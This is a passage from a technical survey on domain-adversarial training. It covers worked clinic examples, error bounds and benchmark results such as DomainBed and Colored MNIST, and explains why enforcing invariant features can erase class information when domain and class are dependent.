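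For the clinics, features that state only the diagnosis score 0 − 0.469γ on the objective, and the fully invariant features score 0.8 − γ. Lower is better, so the invariant features win once

$$\gamma > \frac{0.8}{0.531} \approx 1.5.$$

This compares only two encoders. The best encoder begins to blur the diagnosis at a lower weight, because it can give the ambiguous code to some of the patients and leave the others alone. Start with features that state the diagnosis, and move a few of A's ill patients and equally many of B's healthy patients to the ambiguous code. Each patient moved adds one bit of uncertainty about the class. The ambiguous code also leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the clinic, but the codes these patients left now reveal slightly less of a majority, and accounting for that gives a net gain in domain uncertainty of

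$$1 - \log_2\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where α is the share of clinic A among patients with the "ill" code. At the start α is 0.9 and the gain is 0.848 bits, so the move pays if γ is above 1/0.848, or about 1.18. As more of A's ill patients leave the code, α falls and the gain shrinks, until another move no longer pays. Solving for that point gives the best features for each weight:

| Weight γ | Patients with the ambiguous code | Best diagnostic accuracy | Best discriminator accuracy |
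|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.18 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 96% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| 2 | 66% | 67% | 57% |
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 51% |
| no limit | 80% | 60% | 50% |

Most of the drop in the best diagnostic accuracy, 22 percentage points, occurs between weights of 1.2 and 1.5, so a developer who searches over powers of ten would go straight from no drop to almost the largest possible one.

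All of these encoders need images that reveal the clinic, since they treat an ill patient from A differently from an ill patient from B. It may seem odd that an encoder has to detect the clinic in order to hide it. But if the images showed the diagnosis and nothing else about the clinic, full invariance would be even more costly. An encoder would then have to choose a code from the diagnosis alone. Write p(h|ill) and p(h|healthy) for how often it uses code h for each diagnosis. Equal use of the code in both clinics requires

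$$0.9\,p(h|\text{ill}) + 0.1\,p(h|\text{healthy}) = 0.1\,p(h|\text{ill}) + 0.9\,p(h|\text{healthy}),$$

which is true only if p(h|ill) = p(h|healthy). The code then says nothing about the diagnosis, and the full bit of uncertainty remains. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, proved this for any two dependent yes-or-no variables, one of them private and the other observed. In this version of the example the best features keep the whole diagnosis until γ reaches 1/0.531, or about 1.9, and none of it above that.

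This second case is pure label shift, so there is no difference between scanners to remove. Domain-adversarial training can only do harm here, but a developer would take a discriminator's 90% accuracy as evidence that the training was needed.

### Contradictory gradients

Training changes the encoder in small steps, and the conflict appears in the gradients for individual patients. Suppose the feature is a single number, +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one. A discriminator that has learned the true proportions gives odds of 9 to 1 that an ill patient came from clinic A, and 1 to 9 for a healthy patient. Its log-odds for clinic A are therefore ln 9 ≈ 2.2 at +1 and −2.2 at −1. Assume the log-odds change linearly between these two points.

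For an ill patient from A, the discriminator gives the right clinic a probability of 0.9. The derivative of its loss with respect to the feature is −(1 − 0.9) × 2.2, or −0.22. Ordinary training would raise the feature to reduce this loss. Gradient reversal lowers it instead, with a force of 0.22γ, and so pushes the patient towards "healthy". The class loss pulls the same patient towards "ill". The same calculation for all four groups gives:

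| Patients | Share of data | Effect of the reversed domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, clinic A | 45% | 0.22γ towards "healthy" |
| Ill, clinic B | 5% | 1.98γ further towards "ill" |
| Healthy, clinic A | 5% | 1.98γ further towards "healthy" |
| Healthy, clinic B | 45% | 0.22γ towards "ill" |

The two large groups, A's ill patients and B's healthy patients, move towards each other. They share the ambiguous code in the fully invariant encoder. The two small groups, whose diagnoses are less common at their clinics, move outwards to positions where those diagnoses are clearer.

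At first, the class loss only weakly opposes the reversed domain loss. If the class predictor already gives an ill patient from A a 99% probability of illness, the class loss's pull on the feature is just 0.046, so the reversed domain loss is stronger for any γ above about 0.2. The class loss's pull grows as the feature falls. With γ = 0.5 and both classifiers held fixed, the forces balance when the feature has dropped from 1 to about 0.67, where the predictor still gives illness a probability of 95%. A modest weight thus brings the classes closer together without mixing them up, which agrees with the earlier result that erasing class information doesn't improve the overall objective when the weight is below 1.

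The pushes on ill patients' features cancel on average, because nine times as many of these patients come from A as from the other clinic, but the push on each is a ninth as strong. An encoder that can't distinguish the clinics from the images has to move all ill patients' features together, so it receives no net push at this point. It receives one only if differences between the scanners, or something else in the images, let it move the two groups' features differently.

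Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, found that gradient reversal worked less well for removing unwanted knowledge from language models than training the classifier and the main network in separate phases. They suggest that reversal gives the smallest gradients to the examples that are easiest to classify by domain, although these most need to change. The clinics show the same pattern, with a force of 0.22γ on the typical patients and 1.98γ on the exceptions. This imbalance may delay the loss of class information in a short training run.

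*Gradient Harmonization in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) treats the alignment loss and the classification loss as two tasks whose gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, and it adjusts both gradients until that angle is acute. This may make training steadier, but it can't remove the trade-off, because the three theorems limit what any encoder can achieve, however it is trained.

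### Why the loss may be hard to see

The theory describes ideal classifiers, unlimited data and, in most of the results above, clean labels. Real training differs in ways that can hide the effect or change its size.

The adversarial weight may be too small for the conflict to appear. Xie and colleagues, whose experiments showed little sign of the conflict, used γ = 1 on the datasets where the hidden attribute was related to the class, and larger weights, 2 and 8, for lighting conditions and for translation from several languages. The usual schedule for domain-adversarial training also ends at a weight of 1. However, Akuzawa and colleagues searched weights up to 10, and in one of their tests the weight they selected by validation was so large that accuracy on the target domain fell sharply.

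Noisy labels make the theorems less informative. If H(y|x) is larger than I(d;y), the second theorem no longer proves that there is a conflict, but there may still be one. Suppose 60% of A's patients and 40% of B's are ill, and the images show nothing except which scanner took them. Then I(d;y) is only 0.029 bits and H(y|x) is 0.971, so the theorem doesn't apply. But invariant features have to drop the scanner, which is the only clue to the diagnosis, and this raises the uncertainty from 0.971 bits to 1. Whenever the input reveals the domain, as almost every chest X-ray from the two hospital sites did, any dependence between domain and class prevents an encoder from being both perfectly invariant and optimally accurate, no matter how noisy the labels are.

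The loss of class information in this example is small, at 0.029 bits. Zhao and colleagues say that their minimum loss, which would be 0.2 bits here, adds to any uncertainty due to noise, but that can't be right in this case because the total would exceed 1 bit, the most uncertainty a yes-or-no diagnosis can have. Noise can also lower the weight at which erasure begins. If the original clinics, with 90% and 10% ill, had images that showed only the scanner, dropping the scanner would lose 0.531 bits of class information and remove a full bit of domain information. Dropping it would therefore improve the objective for any γ above 0.531. Many developers would welcome that loss, since they don't want a diagnosis to be based on the make of scanner.

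A weak discriminator can make features look invariant when they are not. Suppose the encoder gives healthy patients the feature 0 and ill patients either +1 or −1, half of them each. The average feature is then 0 in both clinics. A discriminator whose log-odds are a linear function of the feature reaches its lowest average loss, 1 bit, by giving each clinic a probability of 0.5 for every patient. The features therefore satisfy the objective, and a class predictor that uses the distance from 0 can still identify every diagnosis, but the features also carry 0.531 bits about the clinic. Zhao and Gordon note that limited discriminators produce only approximate invariance, which weakens the trade-off without removing it. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the same linear form, to check whether their features still contained a person's age. Their finding that age was unrecoverable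 is therefore weaker evidence of invariance than it seems.

Trained features can also be far from any theoretical limit. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to predict income from census data, with gender as the attribute to hide. According to their formula, fully invariant features could still hold 0.628 bits of information about income. An ordinary network's features held 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender. Adversarial training reduced these to 0.202 and 0.068. The features lost a small amount of class information, and they still held more information about gender than the 0.037 bits that income itself carries about gender.

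Finally, every quantity in the theorems is defined on the training domains. Akuzawa and colleagues argue that prioritizing invariance will reduce accuracy on a new domain that resembles a source domain, because the erased information would have been useful there. But in two of their tests, at weights of 1 and 10, features trained for full invariance did better on the new domain than features trained to protect source accuracy. They suggest that giving up some accuracy on the source domains sometimes improves accuracy on the new one.

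The two clinics show how little the source loss determines about accuracy at a new clinic. Suppose a third clinic, C, has the same scanner as A, so the fully invariant encoder encodes its patients as it does A's. C's healthy patients all receive the "healthy" code, and its ill patients receive either the "ill" code or the ambiguous one. A predictor that classifies the ambiguous code as ill would diagnose everyone at C correctly, even though it misdiagnoses about 80% of the patients at B. If C had B's scanner instead, the same predictor would classify eight out of nine healthy patients there as ill.

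## What goes wrong when the target domain has no labels

In the clinic examples so far, the developer had diagnoses from both clinics. In domain adaptation, the target domain has no labels. Suppose clinic A supplies images and diagnoses, clinic B supplies only images, and the developer wants a model for clinic B. The discriminator still compares the two clinics, but the class loss covers only clinic A's patients. An encoder can therefore mix up ill and healthy patients at clinic B without raising the class loss.

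### The bound behind adaptation methods

The standard justification for aligning the features of two domains is an upper bound on the target error that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe it as the foundation of many adaptation methods. Write ε_S(f) and ε_T(f) for the source and target error rates of a predictor f. With unlimited data, every predictor in a given class satisfies

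$$\varepsilon_T(f) \le \varepsilon_S(f) + d + \lambda^*.$$

Any two predictors in the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence d is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of predictors. The last term, λ*, is the lowest joint error that any single predictor in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let f* be the predictor whose joint error is λ*. Whenever f is wrong about a target input, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. So f's target error is at most f*'s target error plus the rate at which they disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most d higher than the rate at which they disagree on source inputs. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most f's source error plus f*'s source error. Adding these up gives the bound.

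A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source data and d from unlabelled data. Two predictors that disagree much more often in one domain than in the other can serve as a domain discriminator, so d is small when a strong enough discriminator cannot tell the domains apart from their features. Domain-adversarial training therefore reduces both the source error and d. Estimating λ* would require target labels, and users of the bound have often treated it as a constant.

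Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, pointed out that λ* depends on the encoder. An encoder restricts the class to predictors that use only its features. This leaves fewer pairs of predictors to compare, so d cannot increase, and fewer candidates for f*, so λ* cannot decrease. Alignment can therefore lower the two terms a developer can measure while raising λ*, which cannot be measured without target labels.

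A high λ* also guarantees errors, because no predictor has a joint error below λ*. If the source error and d are both zero, the target error is exactly λ*.

The table applies the bound to the two clinics, where 90% of clinic A's patients and 10% of clinic B's are ill. It assumes that an image reveals both the diagnosis and the clinic, and that the predictor makes no mistakes at clinic A.

| Features | d | λ* | Upper bound on error at B | Actual error at B |
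|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the image | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Diagnosis only | 0.8 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Same distribution at both clinics | 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 80% to 100% | 80% to 100% |

The last row describes an encoder that gives all of clinic A's ill patients one code, "ill", and its healthy patients another, "healthy". To make the clinics look the same, it has to give the "ill" code to 90% of clinic B's patients, although only 10% of them are ill. At best, 80 of every 100 patients at clinic B are healthy people with the "ill" code. At worst, of every 100, all 90 healthy patients get the "ill" code and all 10 ill patients get the "healthy" code.

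All of these encoders have zero class loss and leave the discriminator at 50% accuracy, so each reaches the best possible value of the training objective at any positive invariance weight. When both clinics had labels, the best features kept the whole diagnosis up to a weight of 1.18. Features that contain only the diagnosis would be perfect for clinic B, but they score worse on the objective because the discriminator can use them to predict the clinic better than chance.

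### Perfect alignment with the classes swapped

Alignment can also fail when the class proportions are equal. Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which each input x is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 if they are below 3/2. A predictor that assigns class 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right in both domains, so λ* is 0.

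Now let an encoder shift the two domains onto each other:

$$h = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \le 0, \\ x - 1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

The source and target features are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But class 1 occupies the upper half of this range in the source domain and the lower half in the target domain, so at every feature value, a predictor is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every predictor's joint error, the sum of its source and target errors, is therefore exactly 1, and a predictor that is perfect on the source domain is wrong about every target input.

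The example shows that features can have the same distribution in two domains but indicate different classes in each. It is not evidence about domain-class dependence, because half of the inputs in each domain belong to each class, so I(d;y) is zero. A different encoder, which maps target inputs to 2 − x instead of x − 1, aligns the domains just as well and makes no errors in either. The source labels and the unlabelled target inputs give no reason to prefer one encoder to the other.

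Johansson and colleagues gave an example in which both domains share a labelling rule. Inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and a point belongs to class 1 if its vertical coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points fill the other two. The encoder may keep either coordinate. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, and each predicts the source class perfectly, since source points on the left are always in the upper half. The rule learned from the horizontal coordinate is always wrong on the target domain. So alignment can fail even when the encoder could have chosen a perfect invariant feature.

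*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the upper bound with an equality that separates the causes of failure. The target loss equals the source loss plus two corrections, one for differences in how often feature values occur in the two domains and one for differences in the class probabilities at the same feature value. Domain-adversarial training addresses only the differences in frequency, but the failure in both examples comes entirely from the differences in class probabilities.

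Their analysis also helps explain why alignment sometimes works well. In a standard test, the source domain is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the target domain is MNIST-M, the same kind of digits over colour photographs. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which target accuracy was above 55% when training on source data alone, above 80% when unlabelled target images were added, and above 95% with target labels. Wu and colleagues argue that the digit's shape is the only useful signal in both domains, so an encoder that aligns the features almost has to match each digit with itself. The class proportions are also the same in both datasets; if they differed, matching each digit with itself would no longer align the features.

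### How much error unequal proportions force

An aligned encoder can avoid errors only if the two domains have equal class proportions. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of errors when the proportions differ. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence introduced earlier. The distance between the two domains' class proportions is d_JS(y), and the distance between their feature distributions is d_JS(h).

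The proof compares the true classes with the predicted ones. Predictions depend only on the features, so the distance between the predictions in the two domains is at most d_JS(h). Within one domain, an error rate of ε can change the share of either class by at most ε, which keeps the distance between true and predicted proportions to √ε or less. Going from the true source proportions to the predicted ones, across to the target predictions, and on to the true target proportions gives

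$$d_{JS}(y) \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + d_{JS}(h) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}.$$

Since the sum of the two square roots is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)), it follows that

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac12\bigl(d_{JS}(y) - d_{JS}(h)\bigr)^2$$

whenever d_JS(y) is at least as large as d_JS(h).

For the clinics, the divergence between the class proportions is 0.531 bits, so if the features are perfectly aligned, the joint error is at least 0.531/2, or about 0.27. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and it is only 0 for their own example with swapped classes. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) uses the same bound to argue against unconditional alignment in counting tasks.

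The argument from equal prediction rates in the previous section gives a much higher limit of 0.8. A predictor with no errors at clinic A classifies 90% of patients as ill at both clinics, so its error rate at clinic B is at least 80%. When the features are perfectly aligned and there are two classes, this limit is at least twice the Jensen-Shannon limit, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of proportions never exceeds the difference between them.

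The argument extends to imperfect alignment. Let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any set of feature values. The predicted shares can then differ by up to t, and the limit becomes

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |p_S - p_T| - t,$$

where p_S and p_T are the shares of ill patients in the source and target domains. Features that contain only the diagnosis have t = 0.8, so for them the limit is zero.

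Balancing only the labelled data does not solve the problem. If half of clinic A's patients were ill, the proportion of ill patients would still differ from clinic B's by 40 percentage points, and any classifier using aligned features would have a joint error of at least 0.4. If the clinics differed only in their class proportions, a model trained on clinic A's data without adaptation could classify every patient at clinic B correctly.

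### When the images do not reveal the clinic

An encoder can have zero loss at clinic A and still misclassify patients at clinic B only if it can tell the clinics apart, for example by a difference between scanners. Under pure label shift, the clinics differ only in how common each diagnosis is, and images of healthy patients have the same distribution at both. An encoder that gives healthy patients at clinic B the "ill" code must therefore do the same to healthy patients at clinic A, where the labels are available and these errors increase the loss.

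Clinic A's labels do little to prevent the features from losing information about the diagnosis, because only 10% of its patients are healthy. If the features lose all of that information, a predictor can call everyone ill and still have an error rate of only 10% at clinic A. Its error rate at clinic B is 90%.

We can find when training would favour such features by minimizing the objective over all possible codes, with the class loss averaged over clinic A's patients and the domain loss averaged over equal numbers of patients from both clinics. The best code starts to lose information about the diagnosis when the weight on the domain loss reaches about 0.73. With labels from both clinics, this happened at a weight of 1.9.

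At a weight of 1, where the usual training schedule ends, the best features give the "ill" code to every ill patient and to about 59% of healthy ones. The error rate is then 6% at clinic A and 53% at clinic B. So the earlier result that a weight below 1 is safe with clean labels holds only when every domain has labels.

### Why the training measurements look fine

When the images reveal the clinic, domain-adversarial training would appear to have succeeded. The model would score perfectly on new patients from clinic A, the discriminator would do no better than chance, and the feature distributions would match, so a plot of the features would show clinic B's patients grouped with clinic A's. The only odd result would be that the model calls 90% of clinic B's patients ill, and only someone who already knew the illness rate there would recognize this as a mistake.

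*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes that there is no straightforward way to detect such a failure without labelled target data. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023), Wu, Chen and colleagues trace the failures to what they call label-flipping features, which correlate positively with a class in one domain and negatively in the other. They, too, know of no practical check with a single labelled source. With several labelled sources, they derive a lower limit on a model's target error that needs no target labels, but it depends on correctly identifying features that behave the same way within each class in every domain.

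Stopping training earlier or choosing a smaller weight might help, but source accuracy cannot be used to choose the stopping point or the weight. In the clinic example, the best and worst features both give 100% source accuracy.

### Overlap and lost information

Johansson and colleagues argue that alignment is stricter than necessary for adaptation, because the source and target feature distributions only need to overlap, not be equal. If every kind of target input also occurs in the source domain with the same correct label, the source data contain enough information to learn the target task, even if the frequencies differ. A developer can then use importance weighting, which weights each source example by its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain.

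Common penalties can be smaller even when the source covers less of the target. Johansson and colleagues compared two pairs of distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, one of the statistics used in place of a discriminator. In the first pair, the source covered the whole target. In the second, part of the target lay where the source had no data. The discrepancy was smaller for the second pair, although only the first guaranteed that a model could learn the target task from the source data.

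More source data cannot help with kinds of input that never occur in the source domain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives a short proof. Two target problems can agree on all the source data but have opposite labels for these inputs, so no method that learns its labels only from the source can guarantee a low error on both. An encoder can give these inputs features similar to those of source inputs, but that does not determine their labels.

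An encoder can also create a problem by merging distinct inputs. In the clinic example, an image has the same correct diagnosis wherever it was taken. But if an aligned encoder gives clinic A's ill patients and clinic B's healthy patients the same code, the correct diagnosis for that code depends on the clinic. Johansson and colleagues propose an upper bound that includes a term for this loss of information, alongside the weighted source error and the lack of overlap. The loss is zero if one can recover the input from its features, but otherwise it cannot be measured without target labels. They suggest training the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct the input, as some earlier methods do.

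### Experiments with digits

Zhao and colleagues looked for these effects by running DANN on four adaptation tasks drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from photographs. The ten digits occur in different proportions in the three datasets. In all four tasks, accuracy on the target domain rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving.

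They attribute the decline to training the encoder and discriminator for too long when the class proportions differ. The runs are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others. The digits also look different across the datasets, so the encoder may have matched some digits with the wrong ones, as in the examples with equal proportions. The network may also have overfit the source images. The published comparison with ordinary training gives only a single accuracy figure, which does not show whether target accuracy would also have declined during longer training without a discriminator.

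In further runs, they increased the imbalance by removing 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, then adapted to the full USPS dataset. If all ten digits were equally common beforehand, the share of 0 to 4 would fall from 50% to 23%. With a balanced target, perfectly aligned features would then have a joint error of at least 0.27. Averaged over five runs, target accuracy declined more than before, which supports their explanation. But removing the images also cut the training data by about a third, and these runs used more powerful networks than the main runs did.

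Johansson and colleagues tested the effect of class proportions more cleanly. They used MNIST as both source and target and removed one digit after another from the target, so the images of each remaining digit came from the same distribution in both domains. Training on source data alone should do well, because the source covers everything in the target. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when the imbalance was small, but as the imbalance grew it ended up no better than training on source data alone.

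However, the error with MNIST as the target stayed at a few percent, far below the minimum error under perfect alignment. In the most extreme case, the target contained only the digits 8 and 9, which make up about 20% of the source, so perfectly aligned features would have a joint error of about 0.8 or more. DANN must have stopped well short of alignment, so ordinary training may cause only part of the harm that the theory predicts for perfect alignment.

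They also kept each trained encoder fixed and fitted a new predictor to its features using target labels. The new predictors were almost as accurate as models trained entirely on labelled target data. The encoders had therefore kept most of the information about the digits, and much of DANN's error came from a predictor that had learned from the source how features relate to digits. This differs from the erasure of class information described in the previous section. A modest number of target labels could correct much of this error, if the developer can get them.

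### Small changes that select the wrong alignment

If several alignments score almost equally well, a little misleading data may determine which one the model learns. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* by adding deliberately misleading examples to the labelled training data. In their main tests, the added data was 10% of the size of the target dataset. Target accuracy fell to almost 0% in some cases, including for methods that had performed well on the clean data.

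The damage varied widely and was smaller on a set of office-object photographs, where the networks started from features learned on a much larger image collection. Misleading examples from the source domain usually did little harm unless there were many of them relative to the correct ones. The experiments measure what an attacker could do, so they are weak evidence of how often natural data cause the same failure. But they show that good results on a clean benchmark are not evidence that the method has any protection against aligning the wrong classes.

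Mehra and colleagues also proved a lower bound that fits these results. When the source error and the difference between the feature distributions are both zero, the target error equals the rate at which the two domains' correct labels disagree for the same features. Training does not directly control that rate, and the added examples raise it.

### Recent challenges to the bounds

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that bounds like Ben-David's are too pessimistic because they depend on the worst predictor in a class. They assume instead that problems come from a known probability distribution and ask how well the best method would do on average. Their theory covers only cases where the same labelling rule holds in both domains.

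After seeing the data, a learner can rule out some labelling rules and give probabilities to the rest. Dong and colleagues measure the entropy of the resulting class probabilities for each target input and average it over the target domain. They call this posterior target label uncertainty, U. For two classes, with U in bits, they prove that the expected error is at least

$$\frac{U^2}{4} + (e^*)^2,$$

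where e* is the expected error of the best possible learner. In the example with the square, suppose the horizontal and vertical rules were equally likely beforehand. They still are after the source labels arrive, and they disagree about every target point. U is then 1 bit and e* is 0.5, so the expression equals 0.5 and the bound is exact. A learner with good reason to expect the vertical rule would do better.

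One example shows that a target domain can be farther from the source and still be easier to label. The source inputs lie along a quarter of a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the classes. A target on the opposite quarter is easy because such a line always gives opposite labels to opposite points. A target on a neighbouring quarter is harder because the line may cross it in an unknown place. But the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the source inputs must move to match the target inputs, is larger for the easy target.

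This is a fair criticism of upper bounds. The clinic table has a similar case, where features containing only the diagnosis have a bound of 80% but an actual error of zero. The criticism does not weaken the argument from equal prediction rates, which holds for every predictor on perfectly aligned features and does not rely on a worst case. The averaging approach also needs a probability for each possible problem, and a developer with a new clinic would seldom have reliable ones.

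Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, study satellite images taken after disasters. Both the share of damaged buildings and the appearance of the damage vary between disasters. Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error for features that contain no information about the target input beyond what a paired source input provides. The pairing is a mathematical device that matches source and target examples so that their classes agree as often as possible.

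For the clinics, their limit is an error rate of about 9.5% at clinic B, slightly below the 10% from calling everyone there healthy. Unlike the 80% limit, it applies even to a predictor fitted with target labels. But their measure also counts against features that transfer perfectly. A predictor trained at clinic A on features containing only the diagnosis would make no errors at clinic B, yet those features count as less transferable because they carry 0.45 bits of information about clinic B's patients beyond what the pairing provides. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that target labels are necessary whenever class proportions differ. In practice, Wang and colleagues do use some target labels, having labelled 50 damaged buildings, less than 1% of the total, for each of two areas burned in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

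## What benchmark tests show

The theory so far describes ideal classifiers, often with perfectly aligned features. When real networks are trained on benchmark images, invariance methods and standard training usually differ in accuracy by only a few percentage points, and either can be more accurate. Invariance methods lose much more accuracy when the target domain contains a single class. Few of these tests vary only the dependence between domain and class, so it is often unclear how much of a gap the dependence explains.

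### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, each tested with its own datasets, networks and way of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods under equal conditions. Its software, DomainBed, holds out one domain of a dataset for testing, trains on the others, and repeats this for each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried each method with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and the invariance weight. They ran the whole study three times on seven datasets, training 45,900 networks in all.

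The nine methods included DANN and a variant, C-DANN, which aims for class-conditional invariance: within each class, the features have the same distribution in every domain. The table gives the percent accuracy on the held-out domain for the five datasets of natural images and drawings.

| Dataset | Domains | Standard training | DANN | C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | four photo collections | 77.4 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
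| PACS | photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 85.7 | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| Office-Home | four styles of object picture | 67.5 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife camera locations | 47.2 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | six styles, 345 classes | 41.2 | 38.4 | 38.9 |

Standard training averaged 67.0 across all seven datasets, compared with 66.4 for DANN and 66.1 for C-DANN. No other method beat standard training's average by more than one point. Standard training also beat the best published results on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and a set of rotated digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this was due to their larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, which they noted might also improve competing methods.

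DANN's largest drop from standard training, 2.8 points on DomainNet, is weak evidence that invariance hurts performance. CORAL, which also aims for marginal invariance, scored 41.8 there, slightly above standard training. Group DRO, which doesn't align features but gives more weight to domains with larger errors, scored only 33.7. These differences may depend more on how easily each method trains on a large dataset than on invariance.

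The results also give little support to the idea that C-DANN should do better than DANN when domain and class are dependent. On PACS, where they are dependent, C-DANN scored 1.8 points below DANN, although the standard errors of 1.5 and 1.1 points make that difference unreliable. The study used whatever dependence already existed in each of the five datasets and did not vary it.

The scores in the table may also understate the harm because of how Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings. They set aside a fifth of the images from each training domain and chose the settings with the highest accuracy on those images. An invariance weight large enough to erase class information also lowers accuracy on the training domains, so it tends not to be chosen. A developer who fixed the weight in advance could get worse results than those in the table.

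### Colored MNIST

For Colored MNIST, a dataset that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, one can calculate what each kind of invariance permits. The class is whether a handwritten digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), except that a random 25% of the images have the wrong class label. Someone who reads every digit correctly therefore agrees with the labels only 75% of the time. Each image is red or green. Suppose that red goes with "high" and green with "low". The colour then agrees with the label at a different rate in each domain:

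| Domain | Colour agrees with label | Red among "high" images | Red among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Second training domain | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Test domain | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The two classes are about equally common in every domain, so I(d;y) is essentially zero. In the first domain, 90% of the "high" half and 10% of the "low" half are red, and

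$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The same sum gives 0.5 in the other two domains. Colour alone therefore carries no information about the domain, so a classifier that uses only colour satisfies marginal invariance exactly. It violates class-conditional invariance because the share of red images among those labelled "high" differs between the domains.

One can also compare how three possible feature sets would score, assuming the two training domains are the same size. Information and uncertainty are in bits.

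| Features | Uncertainty about class | Information about domain | Information about domain within a class | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 0.610 | 0 | 0.014 | 85% | 10% |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 85% | 10% |

Even with access to the digit, the most accurate predictor in training always follows the colour, because the colour matches the label 65% of the time when digit and colour disagree. DANN does not correct this. Features that contain both reveal a little about the domain, because digit and colour agree in 70% of images in the first domain and 65% in the second. But an encoder can remove that information by dropping either one, and dropping the digit harms label prediction less.

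C-DANN penalizes the colour only slightly. A discriminator given the class and the colour can guess the training domain with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the colour from features that contain both reduces domain information by 0.014 bits and increases uncertainty about the class by 0.300 bits. With ideal classifiers, this improves the objective only if the invariance weight is above about 21. Scrambling the colour in a small, random share of images improves it above a weight of about 12. Class-conditional invariance excludes the colour-only classifier in principle, but at a weight of 1 the training objective still favours it.

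In DomainBed, each of the three domains serves as the test domain in turn, and the published scores are averages over the three. This makes them look better than they are. When the domain with 10% agreement is one of the two training domains, colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time overall, so an ideal predictor learns to use the digit and scores 75%. It follows the colour and scores 10% only when that domain is the target. The average is 53.3%, close to what the three methods scored under the usual selection rule:

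| How the settings were chosen | Standard training | DANN | C-DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images set aside from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Accuracy on a training domain left out | 34.2 | 29.0 | 31.1 |
| Accuracy on the test domain | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.0 |

With the 90% and 80% domains as sources, a colour classifier scores 85% on the held-out images and a digit classifier scores 75%. The first selection rule therefore selects the colour classifier, so it could not have favoured C-DANN for ignoring colour.

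The second rule leaves out one training domain, trains on the rest and measures accuracy on the domain left out. With only two training domains, each run trains on a single domain. The discriminator then has no domains to distinguish, so these runs can't be used to choose the best invariance weight.

The results differ in the direction that theory predicts only under the third rule, where C-DANN scored 3.7 points above DANN and 3.5 above standard training. If the whole gain over standard training came from the case in which the colours reverse, the gain in that case would be about 10 points. But the third rule uses labelled test data, which a developer facing an unknown domain doesn't have, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. C-DANN also remained well below the 75% that reading the digits would give. Arjovsky and colleagues created the dataset for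 invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with the same best linear classifier in every domain. That method scored 70.2% under the third rule.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Colored MNIST and PACS pose different problems, and a method may help with one and not the other. Ye and colleagues tested this by sorting datasets into two groups and running 16 training methods on both. The first group has mainly correlation shift, described earlier, in which features that occur in both training and test data indicate the classes differently. The second group has mainly diversity shift, in which some features occur only in the training data or only in the test data. They define it as

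$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz,$$

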